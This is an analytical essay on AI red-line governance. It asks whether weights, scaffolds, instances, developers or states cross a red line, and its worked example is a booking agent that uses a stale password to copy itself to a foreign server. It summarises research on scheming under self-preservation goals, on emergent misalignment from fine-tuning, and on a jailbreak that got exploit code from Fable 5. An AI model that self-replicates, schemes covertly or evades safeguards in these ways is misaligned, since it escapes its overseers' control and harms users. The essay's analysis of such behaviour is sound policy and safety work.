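# Whether AI red lines attach to model weights, deployed systems, individual instances or responsible actors

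## Red lines and the things that could be charged with crossing them

An AI red line is a behaviour or use of artificial intelligence that an agreement or law forbids, whatever its benefits. Most AI regulation instead lets a company proceed once it has assessed and reduced a risk. Common candidates for red lines include letting an AI system decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, and building one that can copy itself without permission. The idea comes partly from arms control. The treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines rest on the claim that some risks are intolerable and call for a ban, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues note in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026).

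Before anyone can rule on a breach, they have to say who or what committed it. With AI, one could charge the model weights (the trained numbers at the core of a model), the whole system a company builds around them, a single running copy of that system, the company that trained the model, the organisation that deployed it, or a state. The choice changes what an accuser must show, who holds the evidence, which defences are available and what a remedy would apply to.

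### Uses and behaviours

People who write about red lines usually sort them into forbidden uses and forbidden behaviours. In March 2025, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and eight other members of a World Economic Forum council on AI explained the difference clearly in the Forum's *AI red lines*. A use is something people do with AI, such as the kinds of video surveillance that EU law restricts. A behaviour is something the AI system does, and it stays forbidden even when carrying out a person's request would involve it. For example, an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with some independence, must not spy on people through webcams, even to fulfil a legitimate request.

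The council members expect rules on uses and rules on behaviours to need different enforcement. Rules on uses would work like most rules on human conduct, with penalties after a violation, while rules on behaviours could also impose design requirements before release. They think a good red line is well defined and measurable, obviously unacceptable to cross, and the same everywhere. They admit that several of their candidates fall short. For instance, whether advice on a weapon of mass destruction counts as effective depends on what the user already knows and intends. Self-replication, the first entry on their list, looks better defined because a copy either exists or doesn't.

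In red lines on AI behaviour, "behaviour" can mean an act or an ability. The Forum's rule on self-replication is that AI systems "must not autonomously create copies of themselves". The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a civil society campaign that began in September 2025, describes behaviours as "what the AI systems can do", and its sample rule would prohibit developing or deploying systems capable of replicating without human authorisation. Although the two rules share a name, they would apply to different defendants at different times. The Forum's is broken only when a system copies itself, whereas a company would break the Global Call's as soon as it built a system with that ability, even if the system never used it.

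### Where the proposals stand in late 2026

Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, manage the Global Call. They launched it during the UN General Assembly and asked governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent figures and 90 organisations have signed. The campaign endorses no particular line and leaves the drafting to scientists and diplomats, but its organisers report that the same six subjects came up at every workshop they held: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, offensive cyber capabilities, lethal autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety.

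As of early December 2026, the agreement does not exist. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, called for international red lines on 7 September, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, but most of what governments have signed since then concerns testing, incident reporting and oversight. On 21 September, 22 leaders and ministers signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, published by the President of the Republic of Finland (2026). They want mandatory testing before release, and they want UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards and enable verification. In November, six countries and ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a declaration that appears in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The declaration sets no shared risk limits,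 as Stanciuc noted in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it, and CeSIA criticized it as weak.

Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to begin discussions on a multilateral framework for AI risks, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). He wanted them to develop it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He was still asking states to start talks five weeks before the Global Call's deadline, which shows how far they are from meeting it.

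These texts refer to several things that could be charged with crossing a red line. The September call refers to "Frontier AI Models" in its title and "capable AI systems" in its account of recent escapes from testing, but its first demand is addressed to "companies". Under the call, states would convene "when capability thresholds are crossed", but it doesn't specify whether a model, a system or a company crosses them. Türk referred to "AI that escapes its testing environment" without specifying a model, a system or an instance. Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November that accountability must reach "the companies that build these systems", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

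Specialists have not been much more precise. In December 2025, 76 experts from 16 countries discussed possible red lines at the Athens Roundtable, an annual meeting on AI and law. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* records the ideas that drew notable support, though not full consensus. One would ban AI from updating model weights autonomously in real time. Another would deny "advanced models" direct access to the hardware that hosts them, and a third would keep any "system" with superhuman persuasive abilities off the market.

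Some of this looseness is harmless in political statements, which exist to gather signatures and would attract fewer if their wording were precise. But an inspector or a court could not work with it. The Global Call's organisers partly divide the responsibilities: an international body would verify that AI systems comply, national governments would punish violations, and "all advanced AI providers" would be accountable. Since the systems would be inspected but the providers held accountable, a treaty would need a further rule to connect the two.

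### What national rules already forbid

National rules are further along than the diplomacy, but they mostly forbid different things. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) reviewed the statutes, guidance, strategies and pending bills of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, as they stood on 30 July 2026. They found 127 prohibitions that bear on general-purpose AI and sorted them by whether they target a use, a capability or a harmful outcome. Sorting them into uses and behaviours would have revealed little, because legislatures overwhelmingly regulate what people and companies do.

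Ninety of the 127 prohibitions target a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. About half of the use prohibitions (roughly 45) are in binding law, compared with about a fifth of the capability prohibitions (roughly five). The international debate, however, is mostly about capabilities, with proposals that developers show before release that a model lacks some dangerous ability.

Most existing prohibitions ban uses, and the violator of such a ban is whoever used the system. They therefore offer little guidance on who or what violates a ban on a capability, a question the international proposals leave open. Existing law also does not say how much capability is too much. Schwab and colleagues found no prohibition that takes effect at a capability threshold, and Jackson and colleagues make a similar complaint about the thresholds in companies' own safety frameworks, where a phrase like "meaningful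 uplift" identifies the right concern but gives no number that anyone could enforce.

The rules on loss of control show how far apart the drafting can be. Schwab and colleagues found four versions of this one prohibition:

- Ethics documents in the United Arab Emirates rule out AI that autonomously hurts or deceives people.
- The Australian state of New South Wales has an assessment framework with limits on self-replication and real-time kill switches.
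- Guidelines in India require human approval for critical autonomous actions.
- The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI contains an obligation not to proceed.

An agent that copied itself would breach the New South Wales limit. Under the EU code, the question would be whether a company went ahead when it should have stopped.

The survey is good evidence of what these twenty jurisdictions have written down, but it excludes the United States and China, where developers build most of the leading models, and it doesn't cover military AI in any jurisdiction. Its counts also combine laws in force with guidance and bills.

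### One copied agent, seven readings

Suppose a developer in one country trains a model and publishes the weights. A travel company in a second country downloads them and runs 200 agents to maintain its booking site. One agent is assigned to keep the site online through a planned outage. It finds an old password for a server in a third country, outside the company's network. Without being told to, it copies the weights and its own software there and starts a second agent. The other 199 agents do nothing like this.

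| Link in the chain | What it is | How the event reads there |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The trained numbers that, with the model's architecture, determine how it turns inputs into outputs | These numbers can produce the commands for a self-copy. The same numbers ran the 199 agents that copied nothing |
| Scaffold | The software around the model that supplies instructions, memory, tools and repeated steps | It turned the model's text into commands, and let those commands reach outside servers |
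| System | Weights, scaffold, filters and settings together | A working product copied itself under the settings the company chose |
| Instance | One running copy, with its own context, task and permissions | This agent did it, on this night, with this task and this password |
| Developer | The organisation that trained the model | It published a model able to do this, and its tests either missed the ability or found it tolerable |
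| Deployer | The organisation that put the system to use | It left an old password within reach and did not stop the transfer |
| State | A government with authority over the developer, the deployer or the outside server | It allowed the activity, or failed to prevent it |

All of these descriptions are true, and each suggests a different culprit. The word "itself" in the Forum's list is also more ambiguous than it first appears. If the agent had copied only its scaffold, and the new agent called the travel company's weights over the network, there would be a second working agent but no second copy of the weights. If it had copied only the weights, the outside server would hold a large file that does nothing until someone runs it. Whether either case counts as self-replication depends on which link "itself" refers to.

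### Four questions for any charge

Anyone who charges a link in this chain with crossing a red line has to establish whether the rule names that link, whether the behaviour occurred, what connects the link to the behaviour, and what a remedy would affect.

What can be charged with crossing a red line depends first on the rule's wording. If the rule says that "AI systems" must not copy themselves, an accuser can accuse the travel company's product but will struggle to accuse the weights alone. If it says "models", the developer can reply that its model only produced text and that somebody else's scaffold carried out the commands. The boundary between a model and a system is partly a technical matter. Jackson and colleagues chose to study the whole system, including its tools, scaffold and interfaces, because most attempts to model AI risk would do so. Treaty drafters also have to decide which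 of the two their rule covers, though they need not make the same choice.

Establishing that the behaviour occurred depends on somebody noticing it. Of the 127 prohibitions in the twenty-jurisdiction survey, 56 percent contain nothing about who would notice a breach. Of the rest, more than half rely on the regulated party to monitor itself, and only 14 percent, or about eight prohibitions, identify any other monitor. In the example, the travel company's logs would show the transfer, but the company may not want to look. A rule against merely having the ability requires evidence from tests before release instead, and the developer is likely to hold most of it.

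The single agent is the most directly linked to the behaviour, because its log contains the commands. To charge the weights, an accuser would want to know whether they produce the same conduct in other scaffolds and on other tasks. The 199 quiet agents are some evidence against that charge, though they may have had no outage to deal with. The two companies' link to the behaviour depends on what they knew, chose and could have prevented, while a state's depends on when the law treats private conduct as the state's own. Sometimes it is hard to establish even that AI was involved. Jackson and colleagues report that public databases of software vulnerabilities typically omit any contribution by AI, even when other sources confirm it.

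Remedies differ just as much. The single agent is the easiest target to connect to the act, but shutting it down would accomplish least, because the copy abroad keeps running until someone stops it too. Tightening the scaffold's permissions protects only the travel company's other agents. An order to withdraw the weights would affect every product that uses them, including harmless ones, and the developer can't recall files that strangers have already downloaded. A fine on a company works only if it changes what the company does next.

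## How much of a behaviour comes from the weights and how much from what surrounds them

The case for attributing a behaviour to the weights weakens if the scaffold, the instructions or the tools made the difference. Researchers can test this by changing one thing and keeping the rest the same. In 2025 and 2026 they ran the same weights in different surroundings and put different weights through the same tests.

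### The same weights in different scaffolds

Most of the evidence on scaffolds comes from benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with an agreed scoring method. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks, with 21,730 runs in all. Of the two scaffolds it tried on a web-browsing benchmark, Anthropic's Claude models did better in one and OpenAI's models did better in the other, so neither was better for every model.

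The same weights can perform very differently in different scaffolds. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents 39 tasks that involved reproducing a published scientific result from its code and data. GPT-5.4 solved 37 of them in Codex CLI, OpenAI's own coding scaffold. With the same reasoning setting, it solved only 20 in CORE-Agent, a scaffold that other researchers had written for this benchmark. Yet Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 39 in CORE-Agent. Testing GPT-5.4 only in CORE-Agent would have made its weights seem poor at this kind of work.

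The scaffold also changed how the models worked. GPT-5.4 took its answer from a picture of a chart in 1% of runs in Codex CLI and in 56% of runs in CORE-Agent. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in each of two scaffolds, but its outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. Many red lines forbid a method whatever the result, so two systems with the same weights and the same score could differ greatly in how often they use a forbidden method.

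Public leaderboards give weaker evidence for the same conclusion. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) audits 254 entries to SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems. On the benchmark's main 500-problem list, Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared in nine scaffolds and solved between 168 and 317 problems, a range of 29.8 percentage points. The top thirty entries on that list are within 8.8 points of one another. In six of nine comparisons, the gap between two scaffolds varied with the model by more than chance would explain, and sometimes the order reversed. But nobody assigned scaffolds to models at random. Some teams worked harder than others or tuned a scaffold to one model, so the audit can't prove that the scaffolds caused the gaps.

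Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, worked out what such scores can support. Their measure of reliability runs from 0 to 1:

reliability = variance from real differences ÷ (variance from real differences + variance from noise that could change the ranking)

If a model happens to suit a particular scaffold, that is a real difference between complete systems, but it is noise when comparing models alone. Across the leaderboard's nine benchmarks, reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for rankings of model-scaffold pairs and 0.15 to 0.84 for rankings of models alone. Even an unlimited number of tasks would raise the model-only figures by at most about 0.10, because the remaining uncertainty comes from having tried too few scaffolds.

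An inspector who tests one complete system therefore learns a lot about that system and much less about its weights. According to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), the computing power used to run a system also affects its behaviour, in addition to the weights and the scaffold, since many models do better when they have longer to work on a question.

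### The same weights with a different goal

All of those benchmarks measure permitted work. In *SchemeArena*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) studied scheming, which is closer to a red line. An agent schemes when it covertly pursues a goal that conflicts with what its users want. They wrote 400 workplace scenarios, each with a harmless task that an agent could finish without scheming, then added or removed parts of the instructions while keeping the weights the same.

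With nothing added, the models schemed in 22% to 32% of runs. Pressure alone, such as a warning that failure would lead to the agent's replacement, added 2 to 8.5 percentage points. An explicit long-term goal, such as self-preservation or greater influence, raised the rate to 74% for OpenAI's o1, 76% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 81% for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model.

Models responded differently to the same instructions. When the instructions also contained detailed guidance on pursuing the goal, o1 schemed in 98% of runs and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 69%. One safeguard, telling agents that someone was monitoring their actions, though not their reasoning, instead raised the rate by about five percentage points in three commercial models.

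The rates themselves are not very reliable. The models are old by late 2026, and another model simulated the tools. Ruan and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least one model schemed in it when the instructions included a long-term goal and a hint. This favoured scenarios in which a goal leads to scheming, so it probably exaggerates both the goal's effect and the overall rate. The automatic monitor that labelled the runs also made errors. In a comparison with human labels, it caught every case of scheming, but about one in six of the runs it flagged contained none. The published figures add up only if it never correctly labelled a run in that sample as free of scheming.

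These flaws alone still can't easily explain a jump of about 50 points. The jump means that a single line of instructions can matter more than the choice among these models. Anyone who blames the weights for the behaviour would need to show that it occurs without that line, and the 22% to 32% baseline, though flawed, suggests that this is sometimes possible.

### Different weights, same questions

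Fine-tuning experiments instead change the weights and keep the test questions fixed. The best-known result is emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow task makes a model misbehave on unrelated ones.

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on selected questions unrelated to code, such as that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never gave misaligned answers to these questions. With the later GPT-4.1, the rate rose to about 50%.

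Betley and colleagues also trained comparison models to find out which part of the data mattered. Training on secure code produced no similar effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user in the example had asked for it, say for teaching. Insecure code alone was therefore not enough, and they suspect that the model learned from the apparent intent behind it.

A larger study supports the finding but gives reasons not to rely on any single number. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and tested them on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misconduct, including deception and discrimination. For 12 of the datasets they trained a matching model on the same prompts with good answers, and those models showed almost no effect. The misconduct therefore came from the bad answers in the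 training data rather than from fine-tuning itself. But reported rates depend on the questions, the judge and the cut-off for calling an answer misaligned. Models with nearly the same overall rate could also misbehave in quite different ways, so a court could not use an overall rate to determine whether a model had crossed a particular line.

It would be natural to put all this down to whoever did the fine-tuning. Two studies complicate that. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a pattern of internal activity that was already in the model beforehand. When the researchers blocked it during fine-tuning, broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to zero. When they added it to the model that nobody had fine-tuned, misalignment rose to as much as 45.4%. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that a model's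 internal activity before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. The fine-tuner seems to strengthen something that the original developer's training left behind, so "the weights" may already combine two organisations' contributions. (How the law treats a fine-tuned model is a separate matter, which a later section takes up.)

In a second experiment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on number sequences written by a model that had been instructed to be evil. The resulting models gave misaligned answers most often when the format of a question resembled the training data. The original GPT-4o gave none in any format, so the format alone did not cause them.

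*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and Sztyber-Betley, 2026) reports that some models behaved well on the standard questions but misbehaved when a prompt resembled the bad part of their training data, even when that part made up only 5% of the mix. A developer could run the usual tests in good faith, pass them, and release weights that misbehave in a customer's scaffold because its formatting instructions happen to resemble that data.

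### Conduct that takes more than one model

When a system contains several models, there may be no single set of weights to test. Experiments in which models interact do not always have this problem. In *Scheming Ability in LLM-to-LLM Strategic Interactions*, Pham (2025) had four models play games in which one could deceive another, with and without instructions to do so. The deceiver in these games is still one identifiable model, and the other model is its target.

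The question is harder when no component does anything forbidden. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh imagine a company's mental health chatbot. An employee writes that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds their recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside AI service classifies the case as a crisis, and a language model writes a response to a crisis. The employee's passing complaint becomes a formal report to the employer. If a red line forbade AI from filing such a report without a human decision, the system would have crossed it, even though its models only classified the case and wrote text. Testing either model alone would not reveal the violation.

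The example is invented, so it isn't evidence of how often this happens, but it shows why the whole system could be unsafe even if every component passed its tests.

### Why the causes can't simply be divided up

A model's weights and its surroundings both affect its behaviour, and each changes the effect of the other. This makes it a mistake to split a behaviour into percentages and hold the developer responsible for one share and the deployer for the rest, as an invented example shows.

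Suppose the travel company from the previous section replaces both its model and its scaffold, and its agents then start copying themselves. Investigators rerun the planned outage 10,000 times with each combination of old and new model and scaffold. The table gives the breach rate, which is the share of runs in which an agent copies itself. The example leaves out sampling error.

| | Old scaffold | New scaffold |
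|---|---|---|
| **Old weights** | 0.1% (10 runs) | 1% (100 runs) |
| **New weights** | 1% (100 runs) | 20% (2,000 runs) |

Replacing both the weights and the scaffold raised the rate by 19.9 percentage points. Replacing either one alone raised it by 0.9 points, for a total of 1.8 points from the separate effects. The other 18.1 points appeared only when the new weights ran in the new scaffold, so neither part alone accounts for them.

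The size of that remainder depends on whether we assume the two effects add or multiply, and the table doesn't show which assumption is right. If they add, almost all of the 20% combined rate is a joint effect. Each replacement alone multiplies the original rate by ten, so if the effects multiply, together they would produce a rate of 10%, and the joint effect would account only for the further doubling to 20%.

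Lawyers often start with the but-for test, which asks whether the harm would have happened without the thing in question. If the new scaffold stays, going back to the old weights cuts the breaches from 2,000 to 100, so at least 1,900 of them, or 95%, would not have happened without the new weights. The same calculation gives 95% for the new scaffold. The developer and the travel company can each correctly say that the other's change was needed for nearly every breach, but that doesn't relieve either of responsibility.

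The test identifies necessary conditions, but it doesn't measure how much each one contributed. Removing either change takes away 19 points, which adds up to 38, nearly twice the increase that needs explaining. By this test, far too many things also count as causes, including the outage and the server's electricity, because the breach would not have happened without them.

The but-for test can also fail in the other direction. Suppose either replacement alone would have brought the rate to 20%, and making both left it there. Undoing only one would then leave the rate at 20%, so the test would identify neither replacement as a cause, even though together they caused the problem.

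**The Shapley value.** This method does produce shares. It comes from game theory, where the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised it to divide what a group earns among its members. One adds the parts in every possible order, notes how much each contributes when it arrives, and takes the average. If the new weights arrive first they add 0.9 points, and if they arrive second they add 19:

share of the weights = (0.9 + 19) ÷ 2 = 9.95 points

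The same calculation gives the scaffold 9.95 points, and the two shares add up to 19.9. Each share is the 0.9 points that part contributes on its own plus half of the 18.1 points that come from combining the two. The method splits those 18.1 points equally by convention, not because any measurement showed that half of them came from the weights.

The Shapley value doesn't distinguish a case where both changes were needed from one where either was enough. In the variant where either replacement was enough, whichever is made first adds 19.9 points and the second adds nothing, so the average is again 9.95 each. The remedies differ, however, because undoing one change nearly solves the problem if both were needed, but both must be undone if either was enough.

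The shares also depend on how one counts the parts. Suppose the new scaffold consists of new tools and a new memory, and neither has any effect without the other. The agents behave as before, but there are now three parts and six possible orders. The weights' share falls from 9.95 points to about 6.9, and the tools and the memory get about 6.5 each. The developer's lawyer could therefore cut the developer's share from a half to about a third by listing the scaffold as two items. The travel company's lawyer could reduce the company's share in the same way, by splitting the weights into the original training and a later round of fine-tuning.

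Fault depends on what each party knew or should have found out, what it had promised, and what it could have done. Neither calculation includes any of this, so neither shows who was at fault. The table would be the same if the developer had warned customers not to give the new model tools that reach outside servers and the travel company had ignored the warning. It would also be the same if the developer had seen the model copy itself in a test and kept quiet, while the company had asked all the right questions.

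It is unclear how much a developer should have found out about the effects of its training data. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, asked machine-learning researchers to predict what unintended behaviour a training dataset would cause. The researchers were right in 63% of trials, where guessing would have scored 50%. The study searched for datasets with unexpected effects, so ordinary data may be easier to judge. But Ye and colleagues also cite a case Anthropic reported, in which business-skills data used to train Claude Opus 4.7 turned out, after release, to have made the model less honest.

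That partly excuses a developer for missing a side effect, though perhaps not for long. On the same datasets, a leading AI model predicted correctly 86% of the time. A developer that could easily have run such a check but didn't has less of an excuse than one that had only its staff's intuition.

Not every company can fill in the table. The travel company downloaded its weights, so it can keep the old ones and run all four combinations. A company that rents a model over the internet depends on the provider to keep the old version available. Neumann and Singh point out that each party in such an arrangement can usually see and control only the components it manages. While building their leaderboard, Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace the weights behind a service without changing its name or telling anyone. A customer of such a provider might know that its agents had begun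 to misbehave and that its own scaffold had not changed, but not know whether it was still running the same model.

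## Charging the model weights

Despite these complications, charging the weights has advantages. Weights are files that stay the same until someone changes them, whereas prompts and permissions can change from one minute to the next. They also exist before any customer uses them, so a regulator can test them in time to prevent harm. Because every exact copy contains the same numbers, if an inspector shows that one set of weights can plan and carry out a self-copy, that finding matters for every product that runs them, and nobody has to start again with each travel site and coding tool.

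Anyone who attributes a red-line violation to a set of model weights would have to show that those weights were the ones running, and that the behaviour comes from the weights rather than from one particular setup.

### Identifying the weights

Anyone who has the file can identify it by computing its cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from the file's contents. Changing a single number in the file produces a completely different string, and with a good hash function it is practically impossible to find two files with the same hash. If the file on the travel company's server has the same hash as the file the developer published, they are the same weights.

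A hash mismatch proves much less. Providers often round the weights to save memory (quantisation), and the rounded file has a new hash even though the model behaves almost as before. Changing one number out of billions also produces a new hash.

Outsiders usually don't have the file. They send requests to a service over the internet and get text back. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated identification in this situation as a comparison of two samples. An auditor sends the same prompts to the service and to a reference copy of the weights, then asks whether the answers differ by more than chance. Their best test lines up answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which the tokens (words or pieces of words) match:

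distance = average matches within sample A + average matches within sample B − 2 × average matches between A and B

Suppose two answers from the same source match at 12 of 50 positions on average, but an answer from A and an answer from B match at 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If both samples came from the same model, the matches between them would also average about 12, and the distance would be close to zero.

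Gao and colleagues set the test to raise a false alarm 5% of the time. With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, it had a median detection rate of 77.4% for quantised models and for models with a statistical watermark in their text. It always detected a swap between two different models, except within Meta's Llama family, where it missed about a quarter of swaps in the pairs they report. They also tried it on 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had released, and some were further from them than a different model would have been.

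These error rates are fine for a customer deciding whether to complain, but poor for a court. If 50 of 1,000 services ran altered weights, the test would flag about 39 of them and about 48 of the 950 honest ones, so more than half of the flagged services would be innocent. Repeating the test would reduce errors that come from chance, but not errors from harmless differences in how providers run a model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports large distances between copies of the same model, even at a reputable provider. For quantised versions of smaller models, the detection rate stayed below 20% and was usually near 5%, which is no better than chance when the test also flags 5% of honest services.

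*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to allow for the harmless differences. The auditor runs the claimed weights locally and works out how improbable each of the service's answers is under them:

z = (improbability of the answer − improbability expected of a typical answer) ÷ standard deviation

Providers choose their own settings, such as the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. These settings tend to shift all the scores together, so the auditor first finds the temperature at which the scores center on zero. Answers from another model still score unusually high after this adjustment. The auditor counts the answers with z above 3 and fails the service if there are more than an honest provider's settings would produce.

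The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% at each of 26 honest services. When a service secretly sent a tenth of its requests to another model, the new test detected this at least 69% of the time using 200 requests in 13 of 16 settings. Two older tests, one of them adapted from Gao and colleagues, detected no substitutions once they had to tolerate the same range of honest settings. But the new test never detected the substitution in one setting, where a tenth of requests went to the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform. An accuser could easily face that comparison, since a company accused over its newest model may reply that the old one was running.

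Some tests also react to changes unrelated to the weights. The audit in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) flagged a different base model 78% of the time, but it also flagged the same model 61% of the time when only the reasoning effort had changed. If the two explanations were equally likely beforehand, a flag would leave only a 56% chance that the weights were different. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) reports that a model can pick up another model's distinctive style from earlier text in a conversation. A dishonest provider could therefore disguise a substitute by starting the conversation with the advertised model and switching later.

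From all of this, an investigator can learn what a service is running today, but a charge concerns what it was running at the time of the breach. The investigator could in principle score an old log the way *API-TAIL* scores fresh answers, but would need a copy of the weights. For a closed model, only the developer has a copy, so the developer controls the best evidence. A regulator could require developers to deposit a hash of each model before release and to record which file every server loads. The hash would reveal no secrets, but the regulator would still need some reason to trust the records.

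### Tying the behaviour to the weights

Identifying the weights shows only that they were in use. To test whether they were responsible for the behaviour, an investigator would run them in several scaffolds with ordinary instructions, then put other weights into the original scaffold. The case against the weights is strong if the behaviour appears across the scaffolds and disappears when other weights replace them. Testing in one scaffold isn't enough to implicate or clear the weights, as GPT-5.4's uneven scores in two scaffolds showed.

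If every other model does the same thing in the original scaffold, the result is harder to interpret, because the scaffold could be at fault or all the models could have the forbidden ability. A developer accused of crossing a red line would then have a good argument against being singled out, but the result wouldn't show that its model complied.

### The Commerce Department's letter of 12 June 2026

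In June 2026 the US government used export law to impose a licence requirement on two named models. A licence requirement is not a red line, but the case shows how much can depend on what "model" means.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of partners working on defensive cybersecurity. The two share one underlying model, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around those safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

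On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company would now need a licence to export or transfer "the Mythos or Fable models" to any destination or any foreign person, according to the text in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Foreign persons included people inside the United States who were neither citizens nor lawful permanent residents, and therefore some of Anthropic's own staff.

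Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two powers Lutnick relied on. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An existing regulation lets the Commerce Department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the 2018 power before (Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

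The letter named the models and not their weights, a distinction the lawyers who analysed it considered very important. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the weights the "cleanest fit" for export law because they are the technology itself. But Anthropic's weights stay on its servers when a customer abroad queries a model, so a control on the weights alone would have applied to the company's foreign employees and hardly anyone else. To cover ordinary users, Commerce had to treat access to a running model as an export. Mayer Brown's lawyers cite three of the department's own advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that did not treat remote use of software as an export.

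Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's best reply, which relies on distillation. If a foreign laboratory can copy a model by training on its answers, giving the laboratory access might amount to giving it the technology. The essay finds this argument weak because people can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, yet the regulations don't count showing that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

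Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. and switched both models off for everyone, because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time and so could not cut off foreigners alone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over one narrow bypass. It later reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. On the administration's side, David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable, according to Rozenshtein.

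On 26 June, Lutnick partly lifted the restriction. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Anthropic could again provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. Fable 5 remained fully restricted, although it has more safeguards than Mythos 5. Both run on the same underlying model, so the weights could not explain the difference. Commerce had distinguished between the two by who would be using them.

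No court ruled on whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, a US company that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued on 23 June and asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the order (The Next Web, 2026). The company dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it.

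Commerce withdrew the controls on 30 June. Press accounts credited a new safety filter, and Anthropic's account mostly supports this. The company trained an improved classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, and reported that it blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Blocked requests go to the older Opus 4.8. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards, and its researchers considered them extraordinarily strong, according to Anthropic. Anthropic describes no change to the underlying model.

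It is less certain whether the classifier was the reason for the withdrawal. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes a statement in which Lutnick referred to an evaluation of "diversion risks" and did not mention a filter. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), his letter listed three promises by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if the company broke its promises.

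Either way, Anthropic satisfied an order against two named models by changing the system around them and making promises about its own conduct. The same weights that were unacceptable on 12 June were acceptable on 30 June. One can still argue that the weights were the danger throughout and that the classifier only contained it. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau that issued the letter, told Congress that the decision rested on "the risks of the dissemination of the model". On that view, the weights are dangerous, but it is a company that commits the violation, by letting the wrong people use them.

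### Objections to charging the weights

The simplest objection is that weights do nothing until someone loads them onto a computer and connects them to tools. This defeats any charge under a rule against acts, such as the World Economic Forum council's rule on self-replication. It has little force against a rule that bans building or releasing something with a forbidden ability, because most of what the weights lack is ordinary software and rented chips, and anyone who can get the weights can probably get those too.

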